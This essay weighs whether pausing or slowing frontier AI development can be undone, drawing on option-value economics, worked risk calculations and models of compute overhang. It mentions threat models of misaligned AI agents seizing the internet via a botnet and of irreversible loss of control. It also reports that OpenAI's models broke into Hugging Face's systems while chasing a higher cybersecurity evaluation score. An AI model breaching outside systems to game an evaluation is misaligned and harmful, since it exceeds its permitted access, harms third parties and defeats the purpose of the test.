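# The irreversible costs of AI restraint

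## The argument that delay can be undone and disaster cannot

AI restraint means deliberately developing artificial intelligence more slowly than one could. A company can choose it, a state can impose it on developers under its law, or several states can agree to it. A *pause* stops research on new capabilities for a time, while *pacing* only slows it. People who favour either one mainly want time to learn how to control AI systems before those systems can do irreparable harm.

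The *frontier* means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the developers who build them, currently mainly American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Compute* is the computing power, supplied by large numbers of specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Much of the worry about speed concerns *takeoff*, the period in which AI that automates AI research raises capabilities from roughly human level to far beyond it. If each model helps build a better one, people may have less time at each step to notice and correct mistakes. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that progress could accelerate past anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

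Nobody thinks restraint is free. The dispute is over whether its price is only time.

### The premises

The *asymmetry argument* for restraint runs as follows.

1. An AI catastrophe is permanent.
2. People can end a delay at any time.
3. So while it is in doubt whether going ahead would bring catastrophe, they should delay.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, comes close to this argument when she proposes that people avoid building world-seizing machines, "at least while the degree of their apocalyptic tendencies is ambiguous". Anthropic took a milder position in June 2026. According to Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (2026), the company wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt potentially dangerous AI work if necessary. Both statements rest on the idea that waiting has option value, which is the value of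 keeping a choice open until more is known.

Premise 1 is true of only some catastrophes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents (agents whose aims differ from what their developers intended) could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). That would be awful, but people would rebuild. They would not rebuild after extinction, or after an AI system took power and nobody could remove it. The asymmetry argument applies only to irreversible disasters like these, so anyone using it should count only their probability.

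Premise 2 could mean either that a delay can be ended or that it can be undone. People can usually end a delay by lifting the ban or restarting the training run. Undoing it is much harder, because that would mean recovering the choice people had on the day it began. The argument depends on the second, stronger reading, which rests on the unstated assumption that the world after the delay offers the same choice as the world before it.

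Suppose a careful developer is a year ahead of a reckless one and pauses for a year while the reckless one keeps going. When the careful developer resumes, it can still train the model it put off, but it has lost the lead that would have let it spend twelve months on safety and still be first. It loses that lead even if the pause ends on schedule and nobody breaks a promise.

Delay can also make the later choice better than the earlier one, because safety research may advance in the meantime or governments may set up competent oversight. Defenders of restraint are counting on this, but it means they can't describe delay as a wait that leaves everything unchanged.

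The argument also needs a rule that the list leaves out, which is that when people can correct one mistake and not the other, they should risk the one they can correct. The rule is too broad as stated, because anyone following it would have opposed the industrial revolution, a vast change that nobody could reverse. A defender can answer that people in the eighteenth century had little to learn by waiting, whereas AI researchers have working systems to study. That seems a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend on how much researchers will learn during the delay.

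### Costs and irreversibilities

A cost is irreversible when nobody can recover what was lost by any acceptable means. A company that releases a model two months late forgoes revenue, which it can usually earn back later. The death of a patient two months before a cure arrives is irreversible. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later.

One of Grace's examples shows how a reversible delay can cause irreversible harm. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people worldwide every year. The ban is good evidence for Grace's claim that societies often hold back valuable technologies out of caution. Officials could in principle have lifted it at any time, but they took about thirty years to do so, and lifting it could not undo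 the deaths that an earlier vaccine would have prevented.

Many losses fall between these cases, because whether a remedy is acceptable depends on who needs it and what it requires. A company two months behind a competitor might catch up by buying more compute, but a state that has fallen behind a rival might find that its only quick remedies are sabotage or the threat of force, which most people would consider unacceptable.

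A loss can be permanent without being large. Grace complains that people discussing AI risk tend to treat any nonzero force as arbitrarily strong, and the same habit could distort this debate. Delay may destroy something for good and still be the right choice, since the loss may be small compared with a risk of extinction. But if both sides of the choice contain permanent losses, permanence alone cannot settle it, and somebody has to estimate how large and how likely those losses are.

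### Who is holding back

The losses depend heavily on who exercises the restraint.

Anthropic is the current example of a single company slowing down. It has postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve the model's security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called this delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few" means three, six weeks is about half the lead. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. When one company slows down, the frontier as a whole hardly slows, so patients wait hardly any longer for cures. But the company loses its position and some influence over how others behave. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier,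 Part 2* (2026) that a developer can pull competitors towards good practices more strongly from the front.

When a state slows all its developers at once, their domestic ranking can stay the same, but the state loses ground to other states. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. Some researchers and training runs may also move to countries with looser rules, where the restraining state can see less of their work.

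If rivals restrain AI together and all comply, none of them falls behind, but other losses remain. Chips and better methods can pile up unused and make the eventual restart abrupt. People go on dying of diseases that AI might have cured. The agreement may also collapse or outlast its purpose. Some supporters of an international halt concede much of this, and accept that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections could expose secrets.

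Joint restraint also has to begin before anyone can end it. *Pacing the Frontier* points out that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools for slowing down together. Grace is less pessimistic about coordination, which she thinks doesn't have to mean a world treaty. For instance, countries have barely pursued human cloning, though as far as she knows they never explicitly agreed not to.

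### How the objection took shape

In December 2022, when people worried about AI still tended to dismiss the idea of slowing it, Grace collected their reasons. Some argued that restraint would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, so reckless developers would get there first. Some thought that faster work now might make later progress smoother, or that safety research might be of little use until just before the dangerous systems arrived. Others doubted that regulators could understand the technology. Grace also listed a motive that people voiced less readily, the wish to see the benefits of AI in their own lifetimes. She thought many of these reasons were at least somewhat wrong, and her first-pass answer to whether people should try to slow some AI research was "probably".

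A few months later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Opponents replied during 2023 that a pause would backfire. They argued that it would confine safety researchers to weak models, depriving them of the trial and error their work depends on. Better hardware would accumulate in the meantime, so capabilities would jump once the pause ended. Research would also move underground or to countries with laxer standards. The opponents added that the pause real governments enacted would probably fall short of the one its advocates would design, with gaps in its membership and a messy political fight over when to lift it. These objections directly challenge premise 2, because being able to end a delay at any time is of little comfort if ending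 it is dangerous.

Amodei now partly agrees with the first of these points. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He compares trying to do so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that current models, however, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, the value of a delay depends heavily on when it happens. The asymmetry argument doesn't account for timing, so it would have supported a pause in 2023 as strongly as one in 2026.

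### The dispute in late 2026

Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that the July letter's signatories asked the US government to help prepare the means of pacing AI development in case the world needs them. They did not ask anyone to slow down. The letter came after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

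In September, Amodei went further and called outright for a slower pace. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among developers in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He also insists that the United States can take part in a coordinated slowdown without losing its lead, and he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

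On 30 November he added an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that it includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successor. Freedom Bunker adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Anthropic already waits 14 days itself, with an exemption for safety work.

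The American lead keeps coming up because repeated waits could erase it. The proposed wait is two to three months for each generation of models. If Chinese developers did not wait, and American developers made no progress while waiting, a lead of six to twelve months would last roughly two to six generations. Both assumptions are too pessimistic, since people and older models could keep working during the wait, and chip controls are meant to slow China too. Still, the lead is small enough that the lost time matters.

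Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but his reasons for calling it undesirable do not all apply to the same kind of pause. The fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first counts against a pause by one company or one country, but has little force against one that also binds China. His other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that developers can build it safely, would count against any pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz asks him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties. His answer would show how much of his opposition is about rivals.

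Others dislike the plan for opposite reasons. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, objects that Amodei says nothing about restraining the officials who would control the off switch.

The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump first responded to Amodei's September essay by saying "whoever wins AI, wins". A day later he called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. According to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI, and the state-run *Global Times*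 described the essay as a "Cold War playbook". China objected mostly to the terms, since the essay asked for its cooperation on pacing and also for continued limits on its chips.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that they agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue about risks and benefits. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Before the meeting, Trump had said that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026) reports that on 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies, including Amodei, signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, but each can still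 decide how fast to develop its next model.

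## How to choose when waiting is also irreversible

The asymmetry argument is a loose version of a result economists worked out in 1974. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied how a society should decide whether to develop a natural area when it is unsure what the area will be worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. People can build on spared land later, but they can't restore an old forest after putting a road through it. All three concluded that an irreversible act should meet a stricter standard than ordinary cost-benefit analysis sets, as long as better knowledge is coming.

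### Why the bar rises

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. A planner either preserves or develops the land in the first period, and learns what each use is worth before the second. Let B1 be the net benefit in the first period and B2 the benefit in the second, with 0 for preserved land and 1 for developed land. E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. A planner who preserves the land at first can expect

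B1(0) + E[max{B2(0), B2(1)}],

because they will pick the better use once they know which it is. A planner who develops at once can expect

B1(1) + E[B2(1)],

since they have nothing left to decide. Cost-benefit analysts, Fisher among them by his own account, used to average the uncertain benefits first and choose afterwards. That method credits the patient planner with only

B1(0) + max{E[B2(0)], E[B2(1)]}.

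Picking the better use in each case yields at least as much on average as always picking the use with the better average. So the old method could undervalue preservation but never overvalue it, and the option value is the amount by which it fell short.

Suppose that in the second period a road will be worth 10 for certain, while the forest will be worth either 0 or 18 with equal odds. The forest averages 9, so a planner who compares averages would build the road and get 10. A planner who waits can build the road if the forest turns out to be worth 0 and keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 18, for an average of 14. The option value of waiting is the difference, 4. Building in the first period makes sense only if it earns over 4 more in that period than keeping the forest would.

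The result holds even though the planner in this calculation is risk-neutral. But if building early earns an extra 5, the planner should do so and accept that the forest is gone.

Fisher states that being able to postpone a decision has value only if the planner will learn in the meantime and can still act on what they learn. Defenders of AI restraint can widen the first condition a little, since waiting might make AI safer as well as better understood. But a pause would have no option value if nobody learned anything or made anything safer, or if somebody else built the system during it, however much was learned.

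*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how demanding the first condition could be. In its scenario, which uses judgments by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. A regulator wants to cap the hazard (the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet) at close to 1%, but won't let any milestone arrive more than 12 months late, for fear of a rival. With that delay, the whole takeoff can last at most 30 months. Without protection, the last model's hazard would be about 57 times the cap, and a developer that put all its compute into safety research would need at least 17.2 months to bring it down to the cap. So the regulator can meet both limits only if safety research is at least a little over half as productive as the scenario assumes,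 and nobody has measured that productivity. Gan also notes that a pause removes the danger of the next step in capability but not the danger from models already in use.

Arrow and Fisher's planner makes an all-or-nothing choice, whereas pacing is a matter of degree. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, examine whether the result still holds when people choose how much to do. They define the *irreversibility effect* to mean that someone who expects to learn more should stay at least as close to the most flexible choice as someone who expects to learn less. But a person who expects good information soon might reasonably take more risk now and correct course later. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, tied the effect to people's attitudes to risk. For small risks, they required prudence (roughly,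 how much extra people set aside when the future gets less certain) to be more than twice as strong as risk aversion. Narain and colleagues reply that such conditions guarantee the effect but aren't necessary for it, and that the real exceptions are rather special cases.

If they are right, the effect is robust enough to apply to the pace of AI development. But it only favors staying near the most flexible choice, and someone still has to identify that choice, which is easy when the decision is about a forest.

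### When both choices close doors

Climate policy is harder because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, and companies can't easily recover the money they spend on equipment for cutting emissions. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, considers both problems. People who expect to learn more about the climate may want to emit less today in case the damage is severe and permanent, but they may also want to spend less today on pollution control in case the damage is mild and the equipment is wasted. Both are valid option-value arguments, but they support opposite policies. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, find no simple irreversibility effect when uncertainty is small, because these considerations have opposite effects.

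The same problem affects the precautionary principle, the legal and political idea that lack of proof is no reason to delay guarding against serious harm. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* (Gollier and Treich, 2003) connects the principle to option value and examines when it is efficient, which implies that sometimes it isn't. The paper also explains why precaution is unlikely to emerge by itself in a competitive economy. This explanation fits AI well, since a developer that holds back bears the loss alone while everyone shares the safety.

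The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that a strong version of the principle cannot guide decisions, because regulation creates its own risks, which the principle would also forbid. His point also applies to irreversibility, since precautions can close off options just as the acts they prevent can. The American ban on strep A vaccine trials, for example, closed off options for the people who died while it lasted.

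Building a dangerous AI system may rule out every later choice, and waiting may remove the choice of who builds it. Option-value theory still applies, but whether it favors delay depends on the facts and cannot be assumed in advance.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these quantities trade off. The numbers are illustrative and nobody has estimated them.

A careful developer can build a powerful system now or wait. A safe outcome is worth V = 100 and a catastrophe is worth 0. The risk of catastrophe is p0 = 20% if the developer builds now and p1 = 10% if it builds after waiting. Waiting subtracts c = 1 in value because the benefits arrive late. It also adds a chance q that a less careful actor builds first, in which case the risk is p2 = 40%.

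Building now is worth (1 − p0)V, or 80. Waiting is worth 90 if the developer keeps the choice and 60 if it doesn't, less the cost of 1 either way, so on average it is worth 89 − 30q. Waiting therefore wins when

q < [(p0 − p1)V − c] / [(p2 − p1)V],

which comes to 9/30, or 30%. At exactly that point the overall risk of catastrophe after waiting is 19%, and the one percentage point of safety just pays for the delay.

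Now suppose work restarts in a rush after the delay, raising p1 from 10% to 14%. Waiting still makes the careful developer's own system safer than building now would. But the limit on q falls to about 19%, because the rush shrinks the gain from waiting much more than the loss from being overtaken. Other changes to the assumptions affect the limit as much.

| Change to the example | Waiting wins if q is below |
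|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Rushed restart (p1 = 14%) | about 19% |
| More productive waiting (p1 = 5%) | 40% |
| Waiting brings no safety (p1 = 20%) | never wins |
| Rival as careful as the developer is now (p2 = 20%) | 90% |
| More reckless rival (p2 = 60%) | 18% |
| Costlier delay (c = 5) | about 17% |
| All three risks a tenth as large | never wins |

The last row explains some of the anger in this debate. Somebody who thinks AI is a tenth as dangerous as in the example, but agrees about everything else, should refuse to wait even if no rival exists, because the safety gain is then worth 1, which only just matches the cost of the delay. People can also disagree about that cost. A year's delay is a tiny fraction of V for someone who counts all future generations, but a much larger one for someone who counts mainly people now alive, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does in his model of when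 to launch superintelligence.

A company that stops alone for a year while its competitors are three months behind should assume that q is close to 1. Waiting is then worth only 59 if the competitors are reckless (p2 = 40%). If they are about as careful as the company, as in the row on equally careful rivals, waiting is worth 79, and the world loses almost nothing if they go first. So a company that refuses to slow down because it considers itself more responsible is relying on the gap between p2 and p0, and no company is a good judge of how much more responsible it is than its competitors.

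The example leaves a lot out. It treats a safe outcome as equally good whoever brings it about, which Amodei would reject if the winner were an authoritarian state (raising p2 is a crude way to allow for that). It also gives the developer only one decision, whereas a real developer could wait a month and reconsider. The option to reconsider strengthens the case for waiting only if the developer can tell that q is rising before a rival builds the system.

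### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The calculation assumes that waiting reduces the risk. That depends partly on how people learn that a technology is dangerous, which economists have modelled in different ways.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about the risk of a new technology as time passes. Each sector of their economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched may be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming. In the numerical example, people initially see a 20% chance that the technology is the kind that causes a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive and would leave half of the sectors that had switched unable to switch back. After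 20 years without a disaster, the 20% falls to about 8%. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later, reaching full adoption after about 40 years.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster improvement in the new technology delays full adoption, which then takes almost 60 years. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and if its benefits keep growing quickly, a short delay gives up only a small part of the total. This result holds when the damage in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there. If the damage would be smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

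Treating the 40-year figure as advice about AI would be a mistake. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves say the parameters are hugely uncertain. More importantly, their planner learns at the same rate whether everybody or nobody uses the new technology, which makes waiting look better than it would if some dangers appeared only once people used it.

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) makes the opposite assumption, that regulators discover harms only where people use AI. The more people use it, the likelier the regulator is to notice a problem. Suppose, again only for illustration, that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 4, and that the next period counts for 0.9 as much as this one. A regulator who can't learn should allow AI only if the chance that it is harmful is below 25%. A regulator who will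 learn from its use, and can withdraw it afterwards, should allow it if that chance is below about 39%. Between 25% and 39%, the regulator accepts an expected loss in the first period in order to find out whether AI is harmful.

If regulators can't withdraw AI once people have adopted it, the best choice depends on what they would otherwise have done. Gans finds that a regulator who would have allowed it should hold back somewhat, while one who would have refused may do better to permit a limited trial.

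Gans's assumption seems right for many everyday harms. A laboratory test of a chatbot can't show how a generation of students will study once they all have one. The assumption seems wrong for loss of control, where the first unmistakable sign of danger could be the catastrophe itself. Smaller failures fall in between. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, researchers learned something alarming, and the harm was bearable.

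Regulators can also learn from small-scale use. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first decide whether to release an AI system immediately or test it in a sandbox, a restricted trial, and then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. So it matters a great deal which activity people slow down. Researchers can still study a finished model while its release is held back, but during a pause on capability research they have no stronger model to study, which was Amodei's complaint about pausing in 2023.

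*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that can scale a technology up but never back down, and that learns both by scaling and by waiting. The company wants to scale too fast, because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains. It may also know things that the regulator doesn't.

Their solution is an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator works out how quickly they would scale the technology if they ran it themselves, and forbids the company to go faster. The limit moves as news comes in, and the company is free to stay below it. Because the company is keener on risk than society is, any decision to stay below the limit probably means that it has seen something worrying, and society is better off for its caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the company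 knows and however keen on risk it is. They also prove that, among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one that a regulator would never have reason to replace later on. (In their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the best rule was a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota.)

The waiting period in Amodei's outline is a little like this, since an agency could extend it after bad news. But Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say how fast AI developers should go. They think the 2023 pause letter looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful models have done no significant harm and have taught researchers a great deal. They also think policy action may still be some way off. Their point about learning is strong, but their point about harm is weaker, because even a 20% risk of disaster would leave the world unharmed four times out of five.

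Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Koh and Sanguanmoo all leave out rivals beyond the regulator's reach. In their models, a regulator who delays a decision can always make it later. This is equivalent to setting q to zero in the worked example, where waiting is better by 9 points. Their models can help estimate the gain from waiting, but not whether the regulator will still have the choice afterward.

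### Buying the option without the delay

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose a strategy of the same name for preserving option value without slowing AI down. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later, by recruiting experts, setting up secure testing, getting information from developers and preparing flexible legal powers.

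Winter and Bullock assume that AI might bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. They also assume that some government oversight is inevitable, because the technology will have military uses, and that governments need years to build the capacity for it. They conclude that governments should spend almost any amount of money and political capital on preparation, even on measures with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. They expect the burden on AI companies to be negligible.

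Their objections to stricter regulation resemble Sunstein's. One is the familiar worry that authoritarian states would keep developing AI anyway. They also point out that AI might prevent other catastrophes, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, so delaying it could cause irreversible harm too. And regulation tends to persist, so a government that starts with the wrong rules may struggle to change them.

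In the worked example, radical optionality keeps c and q near zero because nobody slows down. That is an attraction, and people who favour restraint should want most of radical optionality anyway. The July letter from frontier employees asked for much the same thing. The calculation about spending is less convincing, because a measure that fails to help might do harm rather than have no effect. Winter and Bullock warn against counterproductive measures, but strong new powers over AI could be dangerous in the wrong hands, which was Le Pogam's complaint about Amodei's plan.

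Radical optionality also gives safety researchers no extra time. If p1 is lower than p0 only because researchers had a year to work, a well-prepared government that never slows anything down will still face a risk of p0. It gains the ability to slow things down later, which is worth having only if officials recognise the moment and restraint still works by then. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough once serious dangers appear. They also say that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years. The AI Futures Project estimates that a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months, so a government that waited for takeoff before it began preparing would probably be ready only after it was over.

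## Compute that accumulates during a pause

In the worked example, a careful developer could accept a 30% chance of being overtaken, but only about 19% if the restart was rushed. Chips are the most obvious reason to expect a rush. A law against training stronger models doesn't stop chipmakers from making chips, so whoever resumes the research will have more of them than before.

Researchers call the surplus a *compute overhang*, meaning computing power that nobody is using for capability research, though it may be doing other work. In the simplest pause described in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, companies would have to use all their compute to run existing models for customers. They would still earn money and could keep buying chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips when the pause begins, half of them doing capability research, and its stock quadruples in a year.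 If it returns half its chips to research when the pause ends, it will have 200,000 doing research instead of 50,000. It can then run four times as many experiments at once, or experiments four times as large. Once it has trained a new model, it can also use the bigger cluster to run more copies of that model to do research.

The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expects the biggest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in a single year, or about 2% of US GDP. These clusters would add to an overhang. The price per unit of computation also falls by 30% a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, so a fixed budget buys about 43% more computation each year.

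### How fast the restart would be

Gan models a takeoff that starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1 between those points. Compute, K, doubles every six months, and t counts the months since the start:

K(t) = K(0) × 2^(t/6)

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

Here x is the share of compute that goes to capability research, which is half at full speed. Because of the square root, a developer needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast. The factor φ(F) represents how much AI helps with its own development, and it rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1. In the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff, compute grows eightfold, which makes research about 2.8 times as fast, and better models multiply that by ten. Research therefore ends about 28 times as fast as it began, and the developer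 covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

Gan presents these numbers as scenario inputs, not estimates. The AI Futures Project, which supplied the 18 months, is highly uncertain about takeoff speed. The six-month doubling is based on the compute used to train models, which has grown at about that rate since the early 2010s. But part of that growth came from developers spending more on each model, so the rate may overstate how fast the world's stock of chips would grow during a ban on training bigger models.

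Now suppose the developer pauses for d months right at the start while compute keeps growing. Since compute doubles every six months, its square root doubles every twelve, so research restarts 2^(d/12) times as fast as it would have begun. The takeoff still needs the same total amount of research. (The factor φ drops out of the comparison, because it depends on how capable the model is and not on the date.) The length of the takeoff after the pause, u, therefore satisfies

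2^(d/12) × (2^(u/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1 ≈ 1.83.

For a 12-month pause, 2^(u/12) is about 1.91, which makes u about 11.2 months. The developer finishes 23.2 months after the original starting date instead of 18, so a year's pause delays the finish by only about five months.

| Pause at the start | Compute at restart | Takeoff then takes | Upper half of capability range takes | End arrives late by |
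|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 18 months | 2.9 months | – |
| 12 months | 4× | 11.2 months | 2.1 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 16× | 6.5 months | 1.4 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 64× | 3.6 months | 0.8 months | 21.6 months |

After a year's pause, research restarts at twice the speed, but the takeoff still takes more than half as long as it would have without the pause. A shorter takeoff leaves less time for compute to grow while it is under way, so by the end research is only about a third faster than it would have been at the same capability with no pause.

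Most of the lost time comes back, which should reassure somebody who mainly regrets late cures. But the people who asked for the pause wanted time, and they gain twelve months with the weakest model of the takeoff while losing almost seven months with models from the middle of it. The AI Futures Project thinks time late in a takeoff is much more valuable, because haste is riskier then and smarter models can help with alignment and governance. If so, a year's pause could be a poor trade even though it leaves more time overall.

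### Whether faster is more dangerous

In Gan's model, whether a faster takeoff is more dangerous depends on where the danger comes from. People who worry about overhangs usually assume that it is always more dangerous.

*State hazard* is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability in the world at all. It adds up for as long as the model is around. *Step hazard* is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it adds up with each gain in capability. The total hazard per month is

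[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is safety knowledge, which scales both down. Adding up the monthly hazard over the whole takeoff gives a cumulative hazard H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The scenario's 75% chance at full speed corresponds to H = 1.386.

To isolate the effect of speed, Gan supposes that safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start then means the developer keeps its first model for an extra year, which adds 12 × 0.00235, or about 0.028, to the cumulative hazard H. Afterwards the developer moves through every later level of capability faster, so it spends less time with each dangerous model, which subtracts 0.201. The step hazard doesn't change, because the developer takes the same steps. H therefore falls by 0.173, and the chance of catastrophe falls from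 75% to about 70%.

In this model, the overhang makes the world slightly safer. The reduction in risk depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have found median risk estimates of 5 to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 10%, the same pause would lower it to about 8.8%.

Timing matters more, because the model in use during a later pause is more dangerous. A 12-month pause raises the total risk if it starts after about month 12.8, when the developer is only about a third of the way through the capability range. Starting at month 15 adds 7.7 percentage points. To avoid raising the risk, a pause that begins only once the danger is plain to everyone would have to include withdrawing the current model, or teach researchers enough to offset the exposure to it.

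The reassuring result for early pauses depends on the assumption that safety research achieves nothing. In that case, time spent with dangerous models only adds risk, so moving through them quickly looks wise, and pacing can be worse than going at full speed. Gan tests a rule that holds capability research to 7.7% of compute and stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 30. With useless safety research, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Hardly anyone who wants restraint believes that safety research is useless, so the exercise helps explain how speed affects risk but is of very little use in deciding whether to pause.

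Gan's second assumption, that monthly step hazard is proportional to speed, is more questionable. Under this assumption, a developer that advances twice as fast faces twice the step hazard each month for half as many months, so the total is unchanged. Citing *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026) by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, Gan points out that if the hazard rose more than proportionally with speed, the rapid catch-up after a pause could add risk.

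If monthly step hazard rises with the square of the speed, and everything else in the scenario stays the same, including the 75% risk at full speed, the faster restart adds about 0.287 of step hazard. That is more than the 0.201 of state hazard it removes, so the chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to nearly 78%. The two effects balance when step hazard rises with roughly the 1.6th power of speed, so the relation needn't be extreme to reverse the result.

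There are good reasons to expect risk to rise more than proportionally with the speed of development. Some tests take a fixed amount of time, such as watching how a model behaves over several weeks of ordinary work. A developer that trains its next model before those weeks are up does so without the results, and one that gets two alarming surprises in a week may not have time to investigate either. Nobody has measured how steeply risk rises, though, and that determines whether the overall effect is to increase or reduce it.

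### Spending the surplus on safety

Gan proposes that a developer with four times the compute after a one-year pause *replay* the original takeoff, advancing at exactly the pace it would have had without the pause. This takes the same amount of compute for capability research as before, which is now 12.5% of the developer's total instead of 50%. The other 87.5% can go to customers and safety research, and the takeoff still lasts 18 months as originally planned, but starts a year later.

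The difference is considerable if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes. In one of Gan's simulations, a developer moves its research compute into safety work for 12 months and then restarts at full speed, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 20%. With a replay after the pause, the chance falls to 15%, though the pauses start six weeks apart, so the comparison is slightly imprecise. A developer that puts all its compute into safety research for a year, and all its spare compute during the replay, reduces the risk to 2%.

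Under that last policy, customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. In a milder version, the developer studies safety for 7.5 months, then gives 21% of its compute to capabilities, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. Customers then lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and a risk of 8% remains. That is a small loss compared with what is at stake in a scenario where the risk starts at 75%. Both policies would do much worse if safety research turned out much less productive than assumed.

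The best time to pause also depends on what researchers learn from stronger models. Under the scenario's assumptions, it is best to pause at the very start. But if safety researchers learn three times as much per month by the end of the takeoff as at the beginning, and half of what they learn at the start is useless by the end, the best time to start a 12-month pause with a replay is month 9.2. Starting then lowers the risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause.

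A replay works only if somebody still limits the developer after the pause ends. A regulator can do this by raising a cap gradually. If a pause ends because a court strikes it down or a government panics about a rival, developers will restart with all the compute they have. So the danger of a compute overhang comes mostly from pauses that end in these ways.

### Whether there would be an overhang

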